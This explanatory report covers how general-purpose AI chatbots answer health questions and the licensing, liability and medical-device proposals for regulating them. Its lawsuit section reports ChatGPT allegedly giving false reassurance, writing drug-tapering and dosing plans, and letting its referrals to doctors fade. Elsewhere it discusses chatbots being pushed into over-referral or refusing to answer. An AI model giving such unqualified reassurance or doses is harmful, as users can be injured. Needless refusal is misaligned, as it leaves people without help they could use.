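# Regulating what general-purpose AI chatbots say about health

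## How chatbots come to answer health questions, and who decides what they say

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers for any subject rather than one medical task. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. People ask them about symptoms, drugs, lab results and insurance bills, often for free and at any hour. A doctor needs a state license to answer such questions for a living, and medical device makers often have to satisfy a regulator before selling their products. General-purpose chatbots mostly reach the public without either step.

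One proposal for changing this is to apply the licensing laws that keep unlicensed people from practicing medicine, and another is to regulate the chatbots as medical devices. A milder proposal would require labels, warnings and advice to see a clinician. Opponents of all three argue that the law should leave access open, since many of the people asking can't easily see a doctor.

### Who asks, and about what

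The most commonly cited usage figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which reports that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health or wellness questions every week. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), from the same month, gives a slightly lower weekly count of one in four of more than 800 million regular users. It also reports that over 40 million people ask a healthcare question each day and that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of all messages. The first weekly count is probably higher because it includes wellness questions, such as those about diets and workouts. By late July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) had raised the figure to more than 300 million a week. The company was still using the 230 million figure five weeks earlier, so the increase is a poor guide to how fast use grew. All of these figures are OpenAI's counts of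 its own traffic.

Independent surveys cover the United States best. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was speed (28%), while 22% cited low cost and 18% wanted information on matters they were uncomfortable talking about. A quarter used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares used them to understand lab results, a treatment or something a doctor had told them. Another use, reported by 15%, was to help decide whether to see a doctor.

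Other polls give roughly similar figures. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year, while a Gallup poll covered in PhillyVoice's *The new 'Dr. Google'* (2026) put users of AI for health at 25%. In an October 2025 Pew survey, 7% used chatbots often for health and 59% never did, so roughly four in ten used them at least now and then, which is more than the June 2026 survey found. EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* presents the same Pew results as a sign that people avoid them. The wording of the question affects the results considerably, and a range of a quarter to two fifths of American adults is about as precise as these polls allow.

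Many of the health questions people ask chatbots have little to do with diagnosis. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI counted 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone, and nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities. In the June survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful. These figures measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since a person whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured will also call the answer helpful, at least for a while.

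### Health information and medical advice

A user might tell a chatbot that one calf is swollen and painful the day after a long flight. The cause may be a strained muscle, which will heal by itself, or a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs and kill. The user wants to know which it is and whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday.

Health information is a general statement about diseases, drugs or tests, not about one person's case. For example, long flights raise the risk of clots in the leg, and swelling and pain on one side are typical signs. Medical advice is a statement about what one person probably has or should do, based on that person's details. An example is "Your swelling is on one side and began after nine hours in a seat, so a clot is a real possibility and you should go to a clinic today." Telling the person to go today is triage, which means deciding how urgently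 someone needs care.

In conversation, health information and advice are hard to separate. A chatbot might reply that anyone with swelling in one leg after a long flight should see a doctor the same day. That sentence doesn't mention the user and could appear word for word in a leaflet, but the user has just described those symptoms and will take it as an instruction. A chatbot can also move from information to advice by asking whether the calf is warm, whether the user has trouble breathing, or whether this has happened before, because each reply gives it a detail it can use in the next answer.

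OpenAI has built the distinction into its instructions to its models. The February 2025 version includes a default rule to "provide information without giving regulated advice", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. A summary by another blogger, phosseini, describes the company's example of a user who feels dizzy. The model should not try to diagnose the person, but should give common causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and encourage a visit to a professional. Applied to the calf example, this approach produces a list of causes and a referral (a direction to a clinician, emergency service or crisis line). It does not settle whether the answer should tell the user to seek care today, which is what matters most if the cause is a clot.

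### Where a company can change the answer

Companies first shape a chatbot's answers in training. The model learns to continue text from a vast body of writing, and the company then trains it to answer in conversation, favoring some kinds of answer over others. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians across 60 countries, who had reviewed over 700,000 sample answers by June 2026. They mark where an answer misses context, sounds too confident or should urge care more strongly. Their comments become rubrics, written lists of what a good answer must contain, and researchers score new models against them. A rubric for the calf question might give credit for mentioning a clot, asking about breathlessness and urging same-day care, so whoever writes it is setting triage policy for a very large number of people.

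Written behavior rules come next. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document of instructions to the company's models, ranked by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override its root and system rules. Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can explicitly override developer-level defaults. Users can override user-level defaults, and even hints from context can override guidelines, the lowest tier. The February 2025 rule about regulated advice was at developer level, so a telehealth firm could lift it for its own app, but a ChatGPT user could not.

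In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits to giving people "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own consumer products. An answer to the calf question that left out the possibility of a clot would fit badly with that commitment. OpenAI also concedes in the document that its released models do not yet fully follow it, so a written rule is better evidence of what OpenAI wants from a model than of what the model does.

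The company or a developer can also steer a chatbot with system instructions, which are messages placed in the conversation alongside the user's own, usually out of the user's sight. With one paragraph of text, a pharmacy could confine its chatbot to questions about prescriptions, or OpenAI could set different behavior for teenagers, without retraining the model.

Filters are separate programs that scan the user's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and can block or replace it. OpenAI supplies such moderation tools to developers. It also monitors live health conversations to flag possible factual errors, and reports that the share of answers with at least one flag fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring doesn't stop the user from reading a wrong answer, but it helps staff find what to fix.

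Finally, a company can change the product screen. It can display a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor or that its answer is not medical advice, show an emergency number, or ask permission before the chatbot uses a medical record. None of this requires changing the model.

Developers limit what a model says through training, instructions and filters, commonly called guardrails. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, call guardrails self-imposed substitutes for formal regulation and argue that they reflect the developer's interests as well as the patient's. They gave randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before an appointment, then examined the conversation logs. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5%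 of the time. They attribute this difference to legal exposure, because a drug recommendation that goes wrong can lead to a lawsuit, while patients and the health system pay for a needless test.

The logs are stronger evidence of the slant than of the motive, since a careful doctor would also advise a stranger against taking antibiotics before an examination. The motive is still plausible, because OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the three goals of the *Model Spec*. The slant is harmless in the case of the swollen calf, because the patient needs a scan. It would matter more to someone deciding whether to keep taking a drug that a doctor had prescribed for good reason.

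### The usage policies, and a ban that was not one

Companies also publish rules for their customers, which are easy to confuse with the rules for the models. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI issued a revised usage policy that prohibited customers from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved.

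Many people took this to mean that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical questions, and posts saying so spread on X and LinkedIn. Some lawyers read it in much the same way. The law firm Hooper Lundy titled its note *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that "model behavior remains unchanged", in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The clause about advice that requires a license had also appeared in earlier versions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

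The clause was probably meant to limit OpenAI's liability. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible onto the user. Another lawyer in the same article, Oliver Roberts, doubted that anyone could know whether this would work as a defense. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, also interprets the clause as an attempt to limit liability, and points out that people could still ask for medical advice as before.

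OpenAI has since reworded the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds credentials. A separate item requires human review when customers automate high-stakes medical actions. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not specifically mention the new wording, though the phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" may cover it.

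The new text is much clearer about whom it binds. It does not apply to a person asking about their own calf, because they are not building or offering anything. A startup that sells a leg-pain checker running on OpenAI's models, with no clinician involved, would probably violate it. Because these terms are for customers, they do not limit what OpenAI's own ChatGPT may tell the person asking about their calf.

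Anthropic's arrangements appear similar, based on outside reports. Baker Donelson notes that the company made a comparable policy revision in August 2025. Chen and colleagues cite its statement that Claude is meant to add disclaimers where appropriate, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance. Bloomberg Government includes Google among the companies that use disclaimers to protect themselves from claims.

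### Chatbots with access to the medical record

In 2026 the largest companies went beyond answering users' questions and offered products specifically for health. On January 7, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users. In this separate space inside ChatGPT, people could connect their medical records, Apple Health data and apps such as MyFitnessPal so that answers drew on their own history. OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This wording matters legally because the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a product is a medical device partly by the purpose its maker gives it. In the Pew survey five months later, a quarter of American adults reported using chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

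The separate space did not remain the main design. People with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, because health comes up when they are planning dinner or a hike. When OpenAI began the wider US release on July 23, for adults on free and paid plans, it let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission each time, but users can turn off these prompts.

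For the person with the swollen calf, this means the chatbot may already know about an earlier clot or a recent operation, which could well improve its answer. The answer also comes closer to medical advice, which differs from information because it is fitted to one person's details. In the Pew survey, 29% of those who used chatbots for health were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not comfortable.

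Microsoft has a rival product, Copilot Health. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a rush by major technology companies between late 2025 and early 2026 to release health chatbots linked to records and wearable devices. It treats these as a different kind of product from general-purpose chatbots because they have a sustained focus on health and use personal data. That distinction was fairly easy to draw in January, but it is much harder to apply to the July version of ChatGPT, where one conversation can go from a restaurant booking to a blood test. OpenAI also sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to hospitals and other healthcare organizations, where its users are licensed professionals.

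### What a government can do about it

At present, then, the company mostly decides what the person with the calf will read, with some help from the physicians it consults and from any developer in between. Liu and Liu want regulators to take a larger part, and to be stricter where the medical stakes are higher, time is shorter, harm is harder to undo, users can act on the answer more directly, and more people use the system. The calf question scores high on every count. The measures available are these, and a government can combine most of them:

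- Prohibition: the law forbids companies to offer chatbots that give some or all kinds of medical advice.
- Liability: a company pays damages when its chatbot's answer injures someone.
- Premarket review: a regulator examines evidence of safety and effectiveness before the company may release the product.
- Labeling: the company must tell users what the chatbot is, what it is not, and sometimes how well it performs.
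- Mandatory referral: the chatbot must direct the user to a clinician, emergency service or crisis line when certain signs appear.
- Monitoring: the company must track harmful answers after release and report them to officials.
- No special rule: the general law on fraud, negligence and consumer protection applies, and companies otherwise go on setting the answers themselves.

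## The case for applying medical licensing law to chatbots

Every US state makes it an offense to practice medicine (broadly, diagnosing or treating people) without a license. Supporters of the licensing approach think a company whose software does these things should answer for it as an unlicensed person would. The best-known bill of this kind is New York's S7263. Its sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill with bad advice faces criminal liability, so a chatbot should meet the same standard.

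### What a license gives a patient

To get a license, a doctor has to finish medical school and supervised training and pass a series of exams. A patient with a swollen calf doesn't need to work out whether the doctor can recognize a blood clot, because the state has already checked. A medical board can also suspend or revoke the license after bad care, and losing it can end a career, which one lost lawsuit usually doesn't do. Doctors also owe each of their patients a duty of care, and may have to pay malpractice damages for breaching it.

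ChatGPT users get very little of this protection. OpenAI picks the physicians who review its sample answers and decides what counts as a good answer, and no medical board can bar a model from practicing. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI over a near-fatal blood clot, treats this as a gap in the law. It points out that an unlicensed person who gave the same advice would be breaking California law, while a doctor who gave it could be disciplined or lose their license.

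The argument has further support in New York, which restricts the corporate practice of medicine. Broadly, this means an ordinary company can't sell medical care, even through doctors it employs, because an employer seeking profit might influence their judgment. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, a note for the law firm Holland & Knight, sees S7263 as an extension of that tradition. It would be odd to let a business practice medicine through software when it can't do so through real doctors.

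The comparison with people has a weakness, though, because an unlicensed person can earn a license and a chatbot cannot. State boards license only people, so a licensing rule for chatbots is in practice a prohibition, at least until some state creates a way for software to qualify.

Licensing is also partly a substitute for checking the advice. A state can't observe every consultation, so it tests the doctor and relies on the result. With a chatbot, a regulator could run thousands of test cases on the same model that the public uses, and would learn more from the answers than from any credential. This considerably weakens the argument from training. It weakens the argument from accountability much less, because a good test score doesn't provide anyone for an injured user to hold responsible.

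### New York's S7263, clause by clause

The idea began as a blunt ban. The Assembly's first draft, from March 2025, barred chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice" and still appears on the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025). The Senate's version a month later, *New York Senate Bill S07263* (2025), dropped that line and took its test from existing criminal law.

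The Senate text bars a chatbot's proprietor from letting it provide "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be a crime if a person did it. The crimes are practicing a licensed profession without a license and falsely using a professional title. The professions include medicine, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, engineering and architecture. A parallel clause covers the practice of law.

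The condition attached to the word "information" narrows the ban. Printing a leaflet about blood clots isn't a crime, so general health information probably falls outside it. Medical advice is more likely to be covered, because New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. Telling someone that the pain in their calf is probably a strain comes close to diagnosing.

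Gonzalez has described the bill more narrowly, saying users could still get general information and advice, provided the chatbot didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, objects in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* that the text goes further and would cover products that never claimed a credential and told users plainly that they were AI. The Council is right about the wording, since a person can practice medicine illegally without claiming to be a doctor. Its other worry, that doctors could no longer use AI to draft clinical notes, looks overstated because a human assistant who drafts notes for a doctor isn't committing a crime.

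A proprietor is anyone who "owns, operates or deploys" the chatbot, including a government body. The definition excludes developers that only license their technology to others. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT, but if a pharmacy built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the pharmacy would be liable, even if its only contribution was a paragraph of instructions. *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, warns that several companies in one supply chain might each count as a proprietor, leaving courts to divide the liability among them.

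The bill would be enforced mainly through a private right of action, which lets harmed individuals sue, not only officials. An injured user could recover actual damages, or compensation for provable losses. If the violation was willful, the proprietor would also pay the user's legal costs. Yolin regards the private right of action as the real departure from tradition, because state regulators normally control the enforcement of licensing law.

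Finally, the proprietor must tell users that they are talking to an AI, in letters no smaller than the largest text on the website, but can't escape liability by doing so. Licensing law already treats people this way, which makes the rule less harsh than it looks. A man who takes out an appendix without a license can't defend himself by saying he told the patient he wasn't a surgeon. Disclosure addresses deception, but licensing law also aims to protect people from incompetence, and a patient who knows about the missing license may still be unable to judge the risk. The Business Council fairly describes the result as strict liability for honest conduct, and supporters of licensing would say they want that.

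### The 2026 rewrite, and where the bill stopped

Gonzalez's bill changed substantially on May 26, 2026. The amended text, S7263-A, is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

| | S7263 (April 2025) | S7263-A (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Giving a response, information or advice that would be unlicensed practice coming from a person | Impersonating a real or fictitious licensed professional in a way that would be a crime for a person |
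| Knowledge | No requirement | The operator must "knowingly" permit it, but can't plead ignorance that a chatbot may not practice |
| Who is liable | The "proprietor", including government bodies | The "operator", including a business's affiliates and beneficial owners |
| Who can sue | Injured users, for actual damages | The attorney general, for a court order and up to $15,000 a day |
| Notice that it is an AI | Mandatory, and no defense | Mandatory, and no defense |
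| User who defeats the safeguards | No exception | The operator is not liable |

The change in the first row matters most. OpenAI would probably not violate S7263-A if ChatGPT told the person with the calf trouble that it was a strain, as long as ChatGPT didn't pose as a doctor. The bill doesn't define impersonation, so an attorney general might argue that answering in a confident clinical voice counts. Still, both Gonzalez and the Business Council use the word to mean falsely claiming to be a professional. On that reading, the bill no longer applies licensing law to chatbots and belongs with the narrower laws against posing as a clinician.

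Losing private lawsuits also removes much of the deterrent. A penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million over a year, a modest sum for the largest AI companies, and none of it would go to the person who was hurt.

A New York State Bar Association committee backed the original bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but thought it covered too many professions at once. The committee suggested starting with those where health, safety or constitutional rights are most directly at stake, which would surely have included medicine. Lawmakers instead kept the whole list of professions and narrowed the conduct the bill covered.

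The bill then ran out of time. LegiScan's bill tracker page, *NY S07263* (2025), shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, without a floor vote. It had also ended up there in June 2025. The Assembly's matching bill had been ready for a vote since June 1. Also on June 5, lawmakers gave final approval to restrictions on chatbots for children, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported, so they weren't refusing to regulate chatbots in general.

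Gonzalez tried again on August 5 with S10675. The new bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps the impersonation standard and adds teachers to the covered professions. It too went to the Rules Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when New York's two-year session ends at the end of December has to start over.

### Bans on AI therapy

States have been more willing to act on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 10. Illinois and Nevada went first, in 2025. Therapy is a natural place to start because it consists largely of conversation, so a chatbot can imitate the whole service, which it can't do for care that involves a physical procedure such as scanning a leg.

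The Illinois law, HB 1806, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering an AI system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their system can provide such care. The law firm Dechert groups Tennessee's SB 1580 with these two as laws against AI posing as licensed professionals, and notes that S7263 covers far more professions than any of the three.

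Such laws probably don't cover general-purpose chatbots. As worded, Nevada's law probably excludes ChatGPT, because OpenAI built it to discuss any subject and doesn't sell it as a therapist. Illinois's law is less clear. OpenAI doesn't advertise therapy there, but a court could decide that the company "provides" it when a user spends an hour every night working through their depression with ChatGPT. The more a law depends on what a company claims about its product, the less it applies to a product that people use for therapy without the company's encouragement.

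California's SB 903 had the same limit. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported in mid-August that lawmakers were still considering the bill, which would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and set rules for AI in formal care. California is missing from Ruder's November list, so either the bill failed or it passed in a form too mild to count as a ban. Either way, it would not have required a general-purpose chatbot to stop discussing depression with a user who brought it up.

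### Prescriptions in Utah and China

Outside mental health, the sharpest dispute over licensing concerns prescriptions. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) describes a Utah pilot that began in January 2026, in which a chatbot from Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Utah's AI office can grant temporary exceptions to state law for such experiments. In April the state's medical licensing board demanded an immediate halt. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that only a licensed practitioner should make it.

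The AI office refused, saying that it had sought doctors' input and that a doctor oversees renewals in the first phase. Utah's arrangement with Doctronic resembles a provisional license, with a fixed list of drugs and a period under supervision. This suggests that a state could include software in its licensing law. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to include because nobody can list everything users will ask.

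In China, by contrast, the National Health Commission issued rules on online medical care in 2022 that forbid AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment and from generating prescriptions automatically. These rules govern hospitals and clinics that treat patients over the internet, so they probably don't apply directly to a general-purpose chatbot answering a health question.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

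No statute specifically addresses chatbots that give medical advice, so injured users have turned to existing licensing laws. In Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, a family alleged that ChatGPT had engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine by recommending drug doses to a student who died. That suit is arguably the first to seek to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice, although The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* repeats a description of the later Winters suit, from July 2026, as the first known case.

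Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had spent two years seeing doctors who, he alleges, largely dismissed his symptoms. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, ChatGPT explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. Such reminders allegedly became rarer the more he used the chatbot, and eventually stopped. By March 2025, it was writing him a dosing schedule for supplements.

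In June 2025 Winters had a series of dizzy spells, one of them during a sermon. According to his lawyers, ChatGPT identified the cause as dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate blood pressure and heart rate. It drew up a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner, and it indicated that his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the chatbot called it "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

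It is hard to tell from Winters' own account what caused his injury. An emergency crew examined him after the sermon and judged him stable. Members of his church thought he should go to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. His doctors later blamed the clots on immobility, which would make the recliner advice the source of the injury. They also thought a series of smaller clots might have caused the dizzy spells. In that case, the first clots may have formed before the recliner plan, and the harm would have come from several weeks of false reassurance.

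Two more suits followed in October. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He also alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

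In the other case, the parents of a young Chinese woman with epilepsy who died earlier in 2026 also sued in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

If the parents' account is accurate, their case best fits a licensing theory. A tapering schedule sets doses of a prescription drug for one patient, and an unlicensed person who drew one up would clearly be in legal trouble. The Winters chats are more mixed, with reassurance, prayer and breathing exercises alongside the drug advice.

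#### How a licensing law becomes a damages claim

California's licensing statute doesn't tell a court how much to pay an injured patient. Winters' lawyers connect the two through a doctrine called negligence per se. In an ordinary negligence case, Winters would have to show what a reasonably careful AI company would have done, and there is very little precedent for that. Under California's Evidence Code, a court instead presumes carelessness if four things are true:

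- The defendant violated a statute.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury came from the kind of event that the statute was meant to prevent.
- The victim belongs to the group that the statute protects.

It would then be up to OpenAI to prove that it had taken due care.

The argument fails unless a court accepts the first step, that a company practices medicine when its model generates a diagnosis, which is a new question. The second step is also difficult. If Winters is right, bad advice hurt him rather than the lack of a license, so his lawyers still have to prove that the advice was bad and that he would have gone to the hospital without it.

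Winters also relies on a newer California statute, which forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human. This part of his claim looks weak because his own lawyers say the statute took effect around January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism.

Licensing is the basis for only one of the plaintiff's claims. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's analysis, counts eight, including defective design, failure to warn and a claim against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The defective design claim could succeed even if the court decides that software can't practice medicine.

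In CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), OpenAI replies that it doesn't intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. This defense is stronger under medical device law, where a maker's intentions matter, than under licensing law, which mainly concerns conduct. An unlicensed healer who prescribes drugs gains little legal protection by telling patients to see a doctor too.

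None of these allegations has yet gone to trial. The court has joined Winters' case with other suits against OpenAI in a coordinated San Francisco proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. A company called Nippon has also applied the licensing theory to the practice of law. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes its suit, which alleges that ChatGPT helped an opponent bombard the company with legal filings.

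### Liability as a way of regulating

Damages compensate the injured person, but the prospect of paying them many times also regulates companies. The government doesn't have to write rules for calves, groins and epilepsy drugs. Each company knows its own model best and decides which precautions are cheaper than the lawsuits they prevent. This can work before any court has ruled. The law firm ArentFox Schiff already advises AI developers to commission independent audits of health tools, limit session length and add automatic referrals. It also tells them to document their safety testing, because plaintiffs will demand the records.

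Lawsuits are slow, however. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Winters nearly died in July 2025, and he sued in July 2026. Any verdict will concern a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

Lawsuits also punish some mistakes far more than others. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a user about a clot, the user may suffer losses worth millions of dollars. If it sends a user to a clinic unnecessarily, the user loses an afternoon and perhaps a few hundred dollars, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. A user who gets no useful answer and stays at home with a clot will struggle to blame the chatbot, because it said nothing wrong. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore have its chatbot send too many people to the doctor or decline to answer, whether or not this makes its users healthier. Perkins Coie similarly expected the original S7263 to lead companies to tightly restrict health chatbots or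 give them up.

Chen and colleagues found that a hospital chatbot hedged on antibiotics but freely recommended tests, which fits this pattern. However, the chatbot operated in China, under different liability rules.

Winters' lawyers ask the court to order "hard-coded refusals" for questions about diagnosis and treatment, and an automatic end to the conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. They also want OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

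### The swollen calf under a licensing rule

Most of the laws and bills that have advanced furthest would change nothing for the person with the swollen calf. The therapy bans don't cover physical symptoms, and S7263-A would matter only if the chatbot claimed to be a doctor.

The original S7263 would make a real difference to what chatbots say. OpenAI could safely let ChatGPT give general information about flights and clots. It would run a serious risk if ChatGPT said "This is probably a strain, so Monday is fine", because that diagnoses one person, and a user who turned out to have a clot could sue. "This could be a clot, so go to a clinic today" is harder to classify. It also judges one person's condition, but any sensible friend might say it, and someone who follows it will seldom have much to sue for. A well-advised company would probably still let its chatbot give that warning, but stop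 it from telling users that their symptoms can wait.

That would be good for a user with a clot, but a user with a strain would make an unnecessary trip. How much that matters depends on whether they can easily see a doctor.

The main problem with borrowing from licensing law is that S7263 would apply the prohibition on unlicensed practice to chatbots without the duty that goes with a license. A doctor who sees a swollen calf has a duty to mention the possible clot and can lose a malpractice case by keeping quiet. A more cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss the calf at all, and that would comply with the bill just as well as a good warning. The injunction Winters seeks has a similar flaw. If the chatbot ends the conversation when a user mentions breathlessness, the outcome depends on whether its last message tells them to call an ambulance, and his lawyers' demands don't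 specify what that message should say.

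## The case for regulating health chatbots as medical devices

Licensing law regulates the people who give medical advice, while medical device law regulates products, usually before they go on sale. A company that sells a blood test for clots has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well the test detects them. When ChatGPT tells someone that a swollen calf is probably a strain, it does much the same job as a negative blood test, but OpenAI hasn't had to show a regulator how often such answers are wrong. Supporters of the device approach think a chatbot that in practice diagnoses people should meet the same standard as other diagnostic products.

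This approach could also avoid the main fault of New York's original S7263, which a company could satisfy by having its chatbot refuse to discuss the calf. A device reviewer can test the chatbot's actual answers and mark down refusals as well as false alarms and false reassurances.

### How the FDA decides what is a device

The agency explained most of the legal test in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing document for outside advisers. For software, the test has roughly four steps:

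1. The product has to meet the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The definition includes any machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease.
2. It has to fall outside the exclusions that Congress added in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: administrative software, patient records, tools for storing or displaying certain data, healthy-lifestyle software unrelated to disease, and some software that supports clinicians' decisions.
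3. The FDA has to want to enforce the law. For many low-risk devices it announces "enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't currently intend to apply the requirements. One example is an app that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".
4. The product's class then determines the review. Class I devices, the least risky, generally skip premarket review. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that theirs is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route called 510(k). Class III devices generally need independent proof of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can take a route called De Novo.

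A general-purpose chatbot would probably need De Novo review or full approval, since there is no obvious equivalent for it to match. In September 2026, MedTech Dive quoted a federal health department spokesperson as saying that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, which produces new text or images. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disagrees, citing a product from the company UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, also describes that product as a conversational front end on a fixed protocol, so the dispute may be over what counts as generative AI. Either way, the FDA has never cleared anything resembling ChatGPT.

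The first step depends on the word "intended". The same thermometer is a medical device if a company sells it for checking fevers, but not if the company sells it for roasting chickens. The FDA's regulation defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. "Objective" means that officials infer the purpose from evidence and don't have to take the company's word for it. The evidence can be the company's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution.

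### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

Ordinary ChatGPT is hard to call a medical device based only on OpenAI's claims about it, because OpenAI offers it for any subject. ChatGPT Health is harder to classify, because OpenAI promotes it for understanding test results and preparing for appointments but states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, student fellow Quincy Martin and Harvard law student Alex Peile argue that this sentence doesn't protect the company. When the FDA decides what a product is for, the evidence it may use includes the maker's knowledge of how customers actually use it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to save the time and cost of a doctor's visit. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to stop them,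 Martin and Peile say, that omission is itself a design feature and shows what the product is for. They argue that one diagnostic function is enough to make the product a medical device, even if the rest of it only promotes healthy living.

The last part of the argument is weak, because a publisher of medical textbooks also knows that worried readers will try to diagnose themselves and does nothing to stop them. A company could also respond to the argument by making its chatbot refuse questions about symptoms, which would be unhelpful.

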